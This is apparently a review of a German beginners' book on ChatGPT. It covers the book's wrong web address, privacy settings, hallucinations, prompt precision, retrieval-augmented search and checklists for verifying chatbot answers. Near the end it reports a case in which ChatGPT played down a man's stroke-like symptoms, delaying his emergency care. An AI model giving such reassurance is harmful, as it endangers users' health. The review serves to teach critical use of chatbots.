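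The book gives ChatGPT's web address with the domain open.ai instead of openai.com. *Texten mit ChatGPT* (2023), a set of slides from the Bavarian economics ministry, has the correct address for that year. The domain open.ai belonged to Guy Ravine, an entrepreneur whom OpenAI sued in August 2023 in a dispute over the name. For beginners this is a worse mistake than the cutoff date, because fraudsters were setting up fake ChatGPT pages at the time and a newcomer has no reason to doubt an address in a book. ChatGPT has since moved to chatgpt.com.

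In 2023, users needed an email address or a Google or Microsoft account to register for ChatGPT. Trying it is free, and people can judge it better that way than from a description. OpenAI uses the chats of private users to train its models unless they switch this off. They have been able to do so in the settings since April 2023, and it is best to do it before asking the first real question.

Users next ask simple questions, then harder ones, and then give instructions. The book presents this less as a method than as what happens to everybody who tries ChatGPT, but it also works as a method. Users get used to the conversation and learn that they can ask again. However, a run of good answers can lead them to trust the next one too much. If Kalai and colleagues are right, ChatGPT should do well on questions about well-known things and badly on questions about obscure ones, however simple both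 seem to the user. It therefore makes sense to start with questions whose answers one already knows, including a few about one's own street, club or profession.

Familiarity alone may not do much to prevent problems with chatbots. In a survey for the trade publication iBusiness, 67.7 per cent of people in Germany used chatbots and almost as many reported problems with them (Graf, *Chatbot-Studie beweist*, 2026). Younger people struggled more than older ones, possibly because they use chatbots more. The survey seems to be mainly about companies' customer-service bots, so it is only weak evidence about ChatGPT.

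The prompt that produced the book's opening is a good example of precise instructions. In two sentences it specifies the type of text, the subject, the readers, the tone and the length. A prompt like this saves several rounds of corrections, but it controls the form of the answer much better than its accuracy. In Google's clip, for example, the question named a subject and an audience, but Bard's reply was wrong, even though it was suitable for a nine-year-old.

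Telling the chatbot more about an illness, a divorce or a quarrel at work makes its answer fit better, but also gives the provider more personal data. Invented names and rounded figures are a reasonable compromise, since a real customer number, for example, hardly improves a letter of complaint.

Schieb and Posch leave readers to decide when to ask a chatbot and when to use a conventional search. One workable rule is to search when a particular organisation is responsible for the answer, as with a train time, a tax deadline or the side effects of a medicine. The organisation's page can also be wrong, but the user knows who published it. A chatbot is often the better choice for ideas, explanations and drafts, which have no single correct answer.

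Many chatbots now search the web using *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which the program fetches relevant texts and the model writes its answer from them. Basic Thinking describes the technique as proven in medicine and law but adds that the available data cannot fill every gap. The links in chatbots' answers help only users who open them, and the EBU's figures on sourcing are a good reason to do so.

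Schieb and Posch call it "enormously important" to look critically at new technologies and consider their long-term effects, and they give the internet's unforeseen surveillance as an example. This is good advice for citizens, but it concerns the technology as a whole and doesn't help users judge whether a particular chatbot answer is true.

Universität Mainz's *Checkliste* (2026) is a procedure for checking a chatbot's answers. Users pick out specific statements, look for each in at least two independent, trustworthy sources, and note where these agree or differ. For figures, they find the original source and check whether the numbers are still current and whether the answer interprets them correctly. They also check that the people named exist and hold the positions given, and that the dates are right. Checking Bard's answer this way would have taken a minute or two, because a search for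 the first picture of a planet outside the solar system quickly turns up the year 2004.

Universität Mainz's teaching guide *Förderung kritischer Informationsprüfung KI-generierter Inhalte bei Studierenden* (2026) lists hallucinations and outdated knowledge among the systematic weaknesses of language models. In *How reliable is ChatGPT?*, the German media-literacy initiative klicksafe recommends practising source criticism in schools, arguing that developers have not trained chatbots to be truthful. Asking a second chatbot is a poor substitute because it may have learned the same mistake from the same websites.

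Checking also takes time, which a user may not have. In Science Media Center's *Chatbots als Erstkontakt bei medizinischen Fragen* (2026), the transcript of an April press briefing, a speaker mentions a man with stroke-like symptoms who went to the emergency department later than he should have because ChatGPT had played them down. Anyone with such symptoms should call the emergency number, 112, before asking a chatbot.
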